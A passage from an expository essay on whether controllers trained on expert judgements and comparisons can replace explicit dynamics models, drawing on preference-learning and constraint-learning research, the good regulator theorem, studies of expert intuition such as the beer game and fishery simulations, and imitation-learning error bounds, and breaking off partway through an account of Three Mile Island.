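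Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the program received exact positions rather than camera images, it did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With images, it was about level with a method that learned a reward function first, but it trained in 10 hours instead of 16.5 and needed less than a quarter as many parameters. The "expert" in these tests was an agent that already succeeded at the tasks every time, and its estimates of future reward supplied the labels. So the judge had already learned the consequences of actions thoroughly before the policy was trained without a model.

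The results with human judges were mixed. Across four data sets, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons, the method was clearly better than its rivals on one (109 against 89 and 87) and clearly worse on another (48 against 72 and 77). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the method did badly there because one person had labelled that data set using rules planned in advance, so the labels may not have reflected regret. If so, judges who deduct points for listed faults, as Waymo's raters did, may convey less of their own foresight than judges who say which behaviour is better.

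*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends the method to judgements about safety. An expert says which of two clips is better and separately labels each one safe or unsafe. The program makes the actions in safe clips more probable and those in unsafe clips less so, while also fitting the expert's comparisons. The paper reports that this method outperformed others that had access to the true rewards and costs. In the braking example, a driver could label a clip unsafe because the car could no longer stop, and the program would learn to avoid such approaches without being given the strength of the brakes.

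### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons still assume that experts judge behaviour by its summed reward. If the experts instead judge by regret, these systems learn an advantage function, which their builders treat as a reward function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences of this mistake.

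If the program has learned the advantage exactly, the mistake does little harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0, and only the best policies achieve it. Reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, because the program could pick the highest-scoring action in each state.

Small errors can matter more. In the goal example, suppose the program has learned every advantage with 0.1 added. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this, because the added amounts cancel out. Moving from three steps away from the goal to four now scores −0.054 and moving back scores 0.1, so the round trip scores 0.046. An agent that adds up these scores without discounting can therefore increase its total without limit by walking back and forth, without ever reaching the goal. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step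 still walks straight there.

If the error is in the other direction, every round trip loses points, so the agent tries to end the task even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 training runs on small grids. The agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the best round trip gained or lost points predicted which agent would do better. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step, which pushed the best score in each state closer to 0.

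Mistaking an advantage for a reward also weakens the argument that a learned reward function will still apply when the dynamics change, because an advantage may not. For example, a driver's judgement that there is no need to brake yet can be right with new brakes and wrong with worn ones, but a builder who has stored that judgement as a reward would expect it to still hold once the brakes are worn.

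Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. The usual tuning method fits a score to people's comparisons of single replies, then trains the model to produce high-scoring replies as if each one ended the conversation. The method works well, though treating each reply as the last seems wrong for a conversation with many turns. If raters judge by regret, the score is an advantage that already counts the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. This would explain why the method works, but it doesn't show that raters look ahead. To do so when comparing two answers to a patient's question, a rater would have to foresee what the patient would do after reading each one.

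### What safe driving reveals

Like comparisons, an expert's safe demonstrations include the dynamics. Inverse constraint learning uses such demonstrations to infer what the expert was avoiding. Qadri and colleagues prove that it finds the unsafe set rather than the failure set (for example, the positions of the trees in a forest).

The first step of the proof compares two drivers, one who tries only to avoid hitting trees and one who tries to avoid every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable. Both have the same choices, because a driver who enters such a state will later hit a tree, and a driver who hits a tree must have entered such a state first. If both want to reach the same place as quickly as possible, they will drive the same way. We therefore can't tell from a record of safe driving which rule the driver was following.

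The second step shows what a learning program makes of such a record. The program first drives without any constraint and with enough randomness to visit every state. It then compares how often it visited each state, ρ_program(s), with how often the expert did, ρ_expert(s), and gives the state a score of

c(s) = log(ρ_program(s) / ρ_expert(s))

The score is infinite in states the expert never visits. The proof also assumes that the expert behaves somewhat randomly and visits every state outside the unsafe set. Under these assumptions, the states with an infinite score are exactly the unsafe set.

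Real experts don't cover the safe states so thoroughly. At 20 m/s, the braking car's unsafe set begins at 25 m. If drivers always brake by 40 m, the record has no examples at that speed between 25 m and 40 m, and the program will treat that range as forbidden. It can't distinguish distances at which braking would be too late from those that drivers merely prefer to avoid. Qadri and colleagues point out that combining records from many different journeys helps, because together they cover more of the safe states.

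The proof also assumes that entering the unsafe set always leads to failure. With gusts of wind or patches of ice, a lucky driver may pass through an unsafe state unharmed, and the record would then make that state look safe.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with their two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish. For each car, they trained expert programs that were given the obstacle's location, and collected about 200 safe journeys between different starting points and destinations. The learning program was given only the journeys. For both cars, the region it marked as forbidden resembled the unsafe set they had calculated from the equations of motion. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the map that the experts rarely visited.

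The agile car's forbidden region was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier researchers had often worked with agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues think this is why those researchers believed their programs were finding the failure set.

### Moving a learned constraint to another vehicle

A constraint that includes one vehicle's dynamics may be wrong for another. Suppose a program has learned from drivers whose cars can brake at only 4 m/s², so it forbids any gap under 50 m at 20 m/s. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 25 m. If it obeys the learned constraint, it will be safe but needlessly cautious.

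The opposite transfer is more dangerous. A program that has learned from the better brakes forbids gaps under 25 m, but a car with the weaker brakes that waits until 25 m to brake hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. Qadri and colleagues consider a controller that uses a model of its own vehicle to plan a route outside the forbidden region. This controller starts braking at 50 m because it predicts that it would otherwise enter the region, so the transfer is safe only because somebody has modelled the new car.

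They suggest recovering the failure set from judgements alone by collecting safe demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that are forbidden for every vehicle. They haven't tested this. For braking cars, it would give the unsafe set of the car with the best brakes, which is closer to the failure set but still larger.

A change in dynamics can also alter the expert's whole strategy. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) found this with a real robot arm in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*. The software that turns commands into movements can make the arm either stiff or compliant (giving way when it meets resistance). To insert a USB plug with a compliant arm, a human operator presses the plug against the port and feels around for the opening. With a stiff arm this jams the plug, so the operator lines it up carefully first.

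Yang and colleagues tested whether information about the new dynamics was enough to adapt old demonstrations. In each test, the robot was given demonstrations of a task under one kind of control and had to do the task under another. It succeeded 27% of the time when it received measurements of how the arm responded to commands, 50% when it received recordings of experts doing a different task under the new control, and 75% when it received recordings of the same task under the new control.

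The recordings were more useful than the measurements because they showed both the new dynamics and how experts had adapted to them. This doesn't mean that a dynamics model is generally less useful than expert judgement, because none of the methods combined the measurements with a stated objective, such as a fully inserted plug, to search for a new strategy. They could only adapt old behaviour, which doesn't show which of its parts were due to the old dynamics.

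### Whether a good controller must be a model

So far, the expert has supplied the dynamics. A separate line of theory concerns whether any controller that works well must contain a model of its system, however it was built. If so, a successful controller built without an explicit model would still contain one that nobody had written down.

The best-known claim of this kind is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less. It concerns a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment, making the outcome as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that such a regulator must follow a deterministic policy, always responding to the same state with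 the same action. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as a model.

By that standard, a regulator that does the same thing in every state could count as a model, though it carries no information about the system. The steam engine's rules would also qualify, because they map the boiler's state to a change in heat, but nobody could use them to calculate the pressure ten seconds from now. Predictability is also a poor measure of good control, since a boiler that always settles at the wrong pressure is perfectly predictable.

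### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues aim to prove a stronger result about the probability P of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Their agent is instructed with goals, which may be sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

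The proof recovers the dynamics using only the agent's choices between goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often a car's wheels lock when it brakes hard on gravel. They tell the agent to brake hard on gravel 100 times and give it a choice of two goals: the wheels lock at most k times, or they lock more than k times. The agent must choose with its first action. A competent agent usually picks the more likely goal. If it picks "more than k" when k is 29 but "at most k" when k is 30, the wheels probably lock about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action produces a complete dynamics model.

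Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The estimate therefore lies between 0.425 and 0.575.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
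| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

An agent that can pursue long sequences of goals must have a good model, even if it fails fairly often. Rare events, which are often the ones that matter most in safety work, are an exception. In the last row, the possible error is almost five times the probability, so even a very capable agent may know almost nothing about something that happens once in a thousand tries.

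In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the dynamics with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals. A cement kiln controller has one task and isn't given bets about how the kiln will behave, so the proof doesn't show that it must contain a model of the kiln. The braking car's controller needs little more than the boundary of the unsafe set, which an expert's judgements can supply without supplying everything needed to predict the car's movements. The claim that a capable controller must contain a model is therefore much more convincing for a general-purpose AI agent than for an ordinary industrial controller.

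Even for a general agent, the theorem shows only that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

### Short-sighted agents and hidden states

An agent that cares only about the next state, by contrast, doesn't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such an agent puts no useful limit on any transition probability. The agent's choices can show that one action is more likely than another to produce a certain result, but both probabilities could still be almost anything between 0 and 1.

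MONA's agents are short-sighted in a similar sense, so the overseer can supply the foresight. The agents may still learn a model because it helps them predict approval, as Christiano expects of approval-directed agents.

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and can see the complete state of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, provided δ is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two bets succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, since the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 for the same P, δ and depth as in the worked example. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals,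 with only two alternatives each, are enough to reveal the dynamics.

An agent that can't see the state of the world must still know how that state changes, because its goals refer to the real state. The agent may even achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying world.

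This exception is relevant to systems trained on judgements. "The patient recovers" is a goal about the real state, while "the rater approves of the reply" is about something the system receives during training. A chatbot could become very good at getting approval with an accurate model of raters and a poor model of patients. How much it learned about patients would depend on how much the raters knew and took into account.

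### Where the model is

Richens and colleagues describe how an agent's goal, its policy and the dynamics are related. Planning uses the goal and the dynamics to find a policy. Inferring what someone wants uses their policy and the dynamics to find the goal. The paper's theorem uses the policy and a range of goals to find the dynamics. An expert's judgements of behaviour are evidence about a good policy, but on their own they can't separate the goal from the dynamics.

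In the braking car example, suppose drivers label an approach bad whenever stopping in time would require braking harder than 6 m/s², which at 20 m/s means any gap under 33 m. That threshold may be the most their brakes can do, or their brakes may be capable of 8 m/s² and the drivers may dislike stopping harder than 6. The labels are identical at every speed, so a controller that copies them will work equally well in both cases.

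Now suppose the brakes wear and lose 1 m/s² of deceleration. In the first case they can provide only 5 m/s², so the boundary has to move out to 40 m. In the second they can still provide 7 m/s², and the boundary should stay where it is. An engineer can't tell from the labels which case is right, but could find out by measuring the brakes, which would supply one small piece of a dynamics model.

A builder who says that a controller needed no world model may therefore mean only that nobody wrote one down. The drivers had one when they labelled the approaches, and a sufficiently general agent trained on their labels would have one too. Anyone can check and correct b in the engineer's braking inequality because it is written as a number. The drivers' knowledge of b is part of a feeling that the car is too close, and they may not be able to say how much of that feeling is about the brakes.

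In a trained policy, b is spread across the network's parameters. Richens and colleagues hope that methods like theirs will let people extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. So far they have extracted models in a world with 20 states, and their method needs an agent that accepts a wide range of goals. A network that only decides when to brake can't be given such goals, so an engineer would have to test it on cars whose braking performance is known to find out what it has learned about the brakes.

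## Whether experts' intuitions match the consequences

A controller trained on experts' judgements inherits their beliefs about the system's dynamics, right or wrong. Before using those judgements in place of a model, a builder therefore needs some reason to think the experts have learned the consequences of actions.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when to trust experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions are remarkably good. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

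Klein's best-known cases are fire crew commanders, who have no time to compare options. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. In effect, they ran a dynamics model in their heads. Other researchers in Klein's tradition studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Interviewers went through past incidents with them and found a range of signs, including some the medical literature didn't yet mention and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

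One of Kahneman's cases is his own work as a psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but his feeling of insight didn't fade. Another is Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

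Kahneman and Klein explain both the successes and the failures of expert intuition by two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning things people can identify beforehand that have a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. The expert must also have had a chance to learn these relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building very probably gives some warning before it collapses, whereas any public information that predicted a share's future price would already have changed its current price. Valid cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Skill improves a poker player's results, for example, even though good players lose many hands.

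Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease.

Skill can also vary between tasks within one profession. A review by James Shanteau listed livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts as performing well, and stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists as performing badly. Physicians, nurses and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this.

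The drivers in the braking example brake thousands of times a year and learn within seconds whether a stop was smooth, so they are probably very good at judging a comfortable gap. But careful drivers hardly ever brake as hard as their cars can. If they always start braking at least 40 m away when driving at 20 m/s, they never learn that 26 m would have been enough and 24 m would not. Their labels are therefore much weaker evidence about where the unsafe set begins than about comfort.

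### Confidence

*Expertise in Decision Making*, a research review by Larrick and Feiler (2015), reports that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time. Asking experts how sure they are and discarding the doubtful labels may therefore still leave wrong labels in the data.

According to Kahneman and Klein, people have no inner signal that distinguishes an intuition based on skill from one that comes from a mental shortcut. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so weak, repetitive evidence can feel convincing. Weather forecasters and engineers are partial exceptions. They get clear feedback, suffer directly for their mistakes, and tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Confidence is therefore most informative in fields that already meet the two conditions, where a builder needs it least.

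### Ordering beer

Clear feedback is hard to get in systems where effects arrive late and accumulate. Sterman (1987) studied such a system in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, using the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the next business down the chain and order more from the one above, which takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

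The only disturbance to the system is that the public buys 4 cases a week at first and 8 from the fifth week on. Sterman analysed 11 games with accurate enough records, played by 44 students and business executives. Costs averaged $2,028 per team, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule achieved in simulation with the same information. Orders swung more widely at each step up the chain and peaked at an average of 32 cases a week at the factory. Players first ran out of beer and then had far too much.

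Sterman found that one formula described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βL)

S is the beer in stock, minus any that the player owes, and L is the beer on order that hasn't arrived. S′ is the player's target, α is the fraction of any shortfall that the player orders each week, and β is the fraction of the beer on order that the player takes into account. Costs were lowest when α and β were both 1. The players' average β was 0.34, so they largely ignored what they had already ordered.

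One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. Suppose this player is 8 cases short. The player orders 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 extra cases, sees no change in the stock, and orders another 5.2 in each of the next two weeks. By then 15.6 extra cases are on the way to fill a gap of 8. A player with the same α and a β of 1 would have ordered 5.2, then 1.8, then 0.6. In the real game, the factory player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69 cases.

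Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a steep rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the true figures. They had blamed customers for swings they had produced themselves. Players forget about actions that haven't yet taken effect, and they don't notice that their own decisions create the conditions they face later. Sterman calls these errors "misperceptions of feedback". The second makes the first hard to correct, because a player who thinks customers are erratic will try to forecast them better, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't prevent the over-ordering.

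Sterman doesn't believe that individual managers in real firms forget what they have on order. He thinks the error is more plausible across a whole industry, where no firm can see how much capacity its competitors are building.

### A fishery with one owner

People with relevant experience can also manage a system badly, as the beer players did. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) asked 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, to each manage a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. The usual explanation for overfishing is that no boat owner gains by leaving fish for others to catch. Moxnes ruled this out by giving each participant sole rights to the stock. Participants still built up an average of 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to an average of 15% below its best level.

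The participants included boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers. Moxnes (2012), in *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, says their investments were consistent with a simple rule of buying more boats as long as profits grow. When they should have stopped buying, profits were large and still rising, and information about how fast the fish were breeding was uncertain. Moxnes compares the mistake to filling a glass through a funnel and turning off the tap only when the glass is full. The boats are like the water still in the funnel because they keep catching fish after the owner stops buying more.

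Few people in the fisheries sector can have had any practice at developing an untouched stock as its only owner, so the task probably fell outside their expertise, and their performance doesn't show that they are bad at their jobs. But someone building a controller to set the size of a fishing fleet would naturally ask people like these to judge its decisions, and they might well approve of buying too many boats.

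### Practice and better information

More information doesn't reliably remove such errors. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a version of the beer game in which they told every player how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the usual business reasons for uneven ordering. Orders still varied more further up the supply chain.

Advice helps somewhat. Moxnes (2009), in *Are advice adhered to?*, put people in charge of a simulated pasture that 1,850 reindeer had overgrazed. The best policy was to remove the whole herd for a year so that the lichen could recover, then bring back about 1,050 animals and build up from there. Without advice, participants kept an average of 1,701 reindeer in the first year. Others received this correct advice alongside misleading advice to keep the herd at 1,800:

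| Advice received | Average herd in first year | Average lichen after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,701 | 12 mm |
| Misleading advice, and correct advice worded by an "activist" | 1,240 | 25 mm |
| Misleading advice, and correct advice worded by a "systems analyst" | 1,450 | 19 mm |
| Best policy | 0 | 30 mm |

Most people compromised between the two recommendations, and only 8% followed the correct one exactly. The activist, who blamed the previous owner's greed, was more persuasive than the analyst, who explained that grazing had exceeded growth. A later experiment, *Challenges for sustainability* (2023), also found that misleading advice removed most of the benefit of good advice.

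A model can help too. In *Do models improve fishery management?* (Brekke and Moxnes, 1998), 64 students set quotas for cod and capelin over 25 simulated years. Some received forecasts from a biological model, some received target stock levels from an economic model, and others received both or neither. Access to one or both models raised scores by an average of 18%.

The students without a model did better than the economic model's unadjusted targets when the fish stocks started low, but worse when the stocks started high. Brekke and Moxnes suspect that students tried to keep the stocks near their starting level, which happened to be close to the best level when the stocks started low. The beer players' targets also stayed close to the 12 cases they had started with. If people are tested from only one starting point, this habit can look like skill.

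There is less evidence about the effect of practice, since the beer players' results came from a single game. Moxnes observes that people learn to turn off the tap early because the glass overflows within seconds. They learn much more slowly about alcohol, which takes time to pass from the stomach into the body. In a simulator, high school students overshot their target for blood alcohol by an average of 86%. Real drinkers who overshoot tend to blame their mood or the type of drink.

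Practice probably works when results follow actions soon enough for people to connect the two. A simulator can shorten the delay by compressing decades of fishing into an hour, but it needs a dynamics model, which is what the experts' judgement was supposed to replace.

### Formulas that outperform experts

Experts can understand the consequences of actions and still apply that knowledge unevenly. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 review of 136 such studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

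Most of these studies concerned fields where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein say formulas have an advantage there because they can detect weak cues and use them consistently. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in which clinicians clearly missed a strong cue that a formula used.

Meehl's formulas were fitted to records of what had happened. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a formula can outperform experts even when it is fitted only to their own verdicts. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he found the weights on the 11 test scores that best reproduced that clinician's verdicts. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Sterman lists Robyn Dawes's work on university admissions among other studies in which simple models did better than people.

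Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people are inconsistent. Suppose a clinician's verdict has a consistent part, which depends on the test scores, and a random part that has nothing to do with the patient's condition. Then

r(verdict) = r(consistent part) × √c

where r is the correlation with the patient's true condition, and c is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from the consistent part. If the consistent part has a correlation of 0.5 and c is 0.64, the clinician's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A formula that recovers the consistent part gets back to 0.5.

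This is a good argument for capturing experts' judgement once instead of consulting them for every decision. The people who taught the steam engine's learning program became tired and erratic, and a program that fits many of their choices can average out much of the inconsistency. A controller trained on ratings can therefore do better than the person who gave them, though only by being more consistent.

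A formula fitted to an expert's decisions can't correct a mistake that the expert makes every time. Sterman replaced each player in the beer game with a formula fitted to that player's own orders, and costs fell by only about 5%. The best values of α and β in the same formula would have cut them by 90%. Almost all of the players' excess cost therefore came from misunderstanding the system, and the fitted formulas reproduced the resulting mistakes.

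The formula also loses anything the expert noticed that isn't among its inputs. If nurses respond to the colour of a baby's skin and nobody records it, the seemingly random part of their verdicts contains useful information. How a builder collects the verdicts also matters. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which junior doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs more accurately if they first read a list of the visible signs. Experienced doctors did worse with the list, presumably because it disrupted how they normally examined patients. Experts should therefore judge cases in the form they usually meet them.

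### Disagreement and AI judges

When one of two options is better and two experts choose differently, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 77% of cases, one of them is wrong in the other 23%, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 88.5%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, though, because people can share a misconception. For example, most of the beer game players wrongly agreed that customer demand had risen and fallen.

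*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) compared AI models' choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and about 50% for guessing.

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, but one trained to reproduce experts' verdicts is another formula fitted to experts, so it has the same limits. Measuring how often it agrees with the experts can't show whether the experts are right. With research proposals, it may take years to find out which was better. Where results come sooner, builders should compare both the AI judge's verdicts and the experts' with what happened.

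When experts differ because each knows a different part of the task, averaging their verdicts wastes some of their knowledge. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) tested this with four simulated judges, each reliable about different behaviour. A simulated walker trained on the verdicts of randomly chosen judges averaged 259 points, while one trained on those of the most reliable judge for each comparison averaged 890.

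The program in that experiment was told which judge was most reliable. With real experts, someone would have to find that out, and asking them how confident they are is a poor way to do so. Some questions may also fall outside every expert's knowledge. For example, physicians who rate a medical chatbot's replies may know the disease well but rarely see how patients act on written advice.

### Four questions about a field

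A builder can check whether experts in a particular field are likely to know what actions lead to:

| Question | How to find out | What to do if the answer is discouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Do the available cues predict the result? | Test whether any person or formula predicts new cases better than chance | Look for better measurements before collecting more verdicts |
| How soon do experts learn the result? | Measure the delay, and count the other decisions they make in the meantime | Use a dynamics model to predict the result, and have experts judge how good it is |
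| How many comparable cases have they followed to the end? | Count cases, including failures, instead of years of experience | Limit the controller to the tasks they have practised |
| Do experts agree with one another and with themselves? | Give the same cases to several experts, then again to the same experts some weeks later | Average out random differences, and check lasting ones against results |

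Comfortable braking does well on the first three questions, and the fourth is easy to test. Braking at the last possible moment fails the third because drivers almost never do it. Responding to an accident at a nuclear power station also fails the third, as the operators at Three Mile Island found in 1979. Choosing the size of a fishing fleet fails the second and third, because boats last for decades and a person can see a fleet grow and its fish stock respond only a few times in a career.

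It makes sense to ask about agreement between experts last, because it is the easiest thing to measure but also the most easily misread. If the experts have never learned how their decisions turned out, their agreement may show only that they had the same training. A builder could start by asking each expert how their last ten decisions turned out and how they know.

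## What happens in unfamiliar conditions and under strong optimisation

An expert's knowledge of how past decisions turned out covers only the conditions at the time. A controller built on that expert's judgement can leave those conditions in two ways. The world may change, as when rain falls on a road that drivers judged in dry weather. The controller's own optimisation may also take it outside them, because a program that searches for the highest-scoring behaviour tends to find behaviour whose score is wrong. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model or judgement is based on and those in which a controller uses it. Dynamics models are also vulnerable to both.

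### The braking car in the rain

On a wet road the braking deceleration b falls from 8 to 4 m/s², and the car's stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 m to 50 m. Drivers who labelled approaches in dry weather called a gap of 30 m safe. A controller that follows their labels starts braking at 30 m and is still travelling at 12.6 m/s (45 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle.

As with worn brakes, the engineer has to change only one number, whereas the drivers have to label approaches again. With b at 4 m/s², the equation gives the right distance at every speed, from 12.5 m at 10 m/s to 112.5 m at 30 m/s. Doubling all the labelled distances would also work, but only someone who knows the equation would know that.

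All this assumes that someone notices the rain. If the software still has b at 8 m/s², the car waits to brake until it is 25 m from the obstacle and hits it at 14 m/s, faster than the car that follows the drivers' labels. A car that copies drivers who habitually brake at 40 m hits it at 8.9 m/s, slower than either. Those drivers' habit of caution gives some protection against changes that nobody has thought of, even though they weren't allowing for rain in particular. An exact calculation removes that protection unless the engineer adds a margin.

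The Sendai trains measured their own deceleration whenever they braked. This works less well for a car, because gentle braking at 2 m/s² is much the same on wet and dry roads. A wet road's lower limit shows only when the driver demands more grip than the road can provide, which may be during an emergency. Drivers can notice wet conditions more easily by looking. If the data had included whether the wipers were on, and drivers had labelled approaches in wet and dry weather, the fitted boundary would have handled rain without any equation. Neither method handles a condition that nobody recorded, such as a patch of spilled diesel.

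### How bad a crash is

In unfamiliar conditions, every available action may be bad. A car that can no longer stop may have to choose between hitting a parked van and going into a ditch. Drivers would label both "bad", so their labels can't be used to choose between them.

Demonstrations leave the same gap. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) shows this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Given 10,000 simulated journeys, a standard method for inferring rewards located the cliff correctly but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off it. The researchers then let the expert choose how carefully to take each step. A step taken with carefulness c goes in a random direction with probability 2^−c and carries a penalty proportional to c.

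Suppose each unit of care lowers the score by 1 point and a quarter of stray steps go over the edge. If the expert chooses c = 8, the last unit of care cut the chance of a fall by 1/1,024, so the penalty for a fall must be at least 1,024 points. The expert declined another unit, which would have cut the chance by only 1/2,048, so the penalty must be less than 2,048 points. With this extra information, ten games by a single human player were enough to recover a severe penalty, though the estimates varied considerably.

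The inference works because the program has information about how much each unit of care reduces the risk. A driver who slows down in the rain may think that a crash would be worse in the wet, or only that it is more likely, and we can't tell which without knowing something about wet roads.

### Small mistakes that add up

A controller can also drift into unfamiliar conditions through its own small mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), an early analysis of programs that copy an expert's actions, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much harm this can do. Let ε be the probability, averaged over a task of T steps, that the program chooses differently from the expert in the situations the expert visits. Suppose also that the program loses at most 1 point per step when it goes wrong.

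If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be at most εT. But a mistake may take the program into a state that the expert never visited. It has no examples to copy there, so it may go wrong on every remaining step. The extra cost can then reach

εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the program makes an average of εT = 0.1 mistakes per task in the expert's situations. In the worst case, all the mistakes happen at the first step and each one loses a point on all 100 steps, so the average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points per task. If each mistake lost a point only on the step where it happened, the average loss would be 0.1 points. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the task, the worst-case average loss is about 5 points.

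These are upper limits, and in many tasks errors do less harm. A car that drifts slightly in its lane can steer back, and human drivers do this often enough to leave plenty of examples. Late braking may have no such examples. If drivers always brake by 40 m, a program that copies them but reacts slightly late will reach 35 m without braking, a situation that is missing from the record.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in which the program performs the task, experts say what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program also learns from those answers. The loss from its mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from a single mistake with little loss. This gives the program examples at 35 m, but the experts now have to judge situations they avoid in practice, so the examples may be poor.

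Dynamics models have a similar weakness, since each prediction starts from the one before. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, lists the accumulation of errors over imagined trajectories among the main ways such models cause harm. A planner can limit this accumulation by observing the real state after every action and replanning from there. A program that copies an expert also observes the real state, but it has no goal to plan towards when that state is unfamiliar.

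### The water level at Three Mile Island

People who follow an expert rule can go wrong in the same way. On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water with steam above it that keeps the rest of the cooling water under enough pressure not to boil. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Its indicator light in the control room still went out, because the light depended on the signal sent to the valve and not on the valve's position.

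As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators used the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much water the whole system held. Their training had stressed never letting the pressuriser fill completely, because without its steam cushion a small disturbance can cause a damaging surge in pressure. The level was rising fast, so within about five minutes of the start of the accident they had turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

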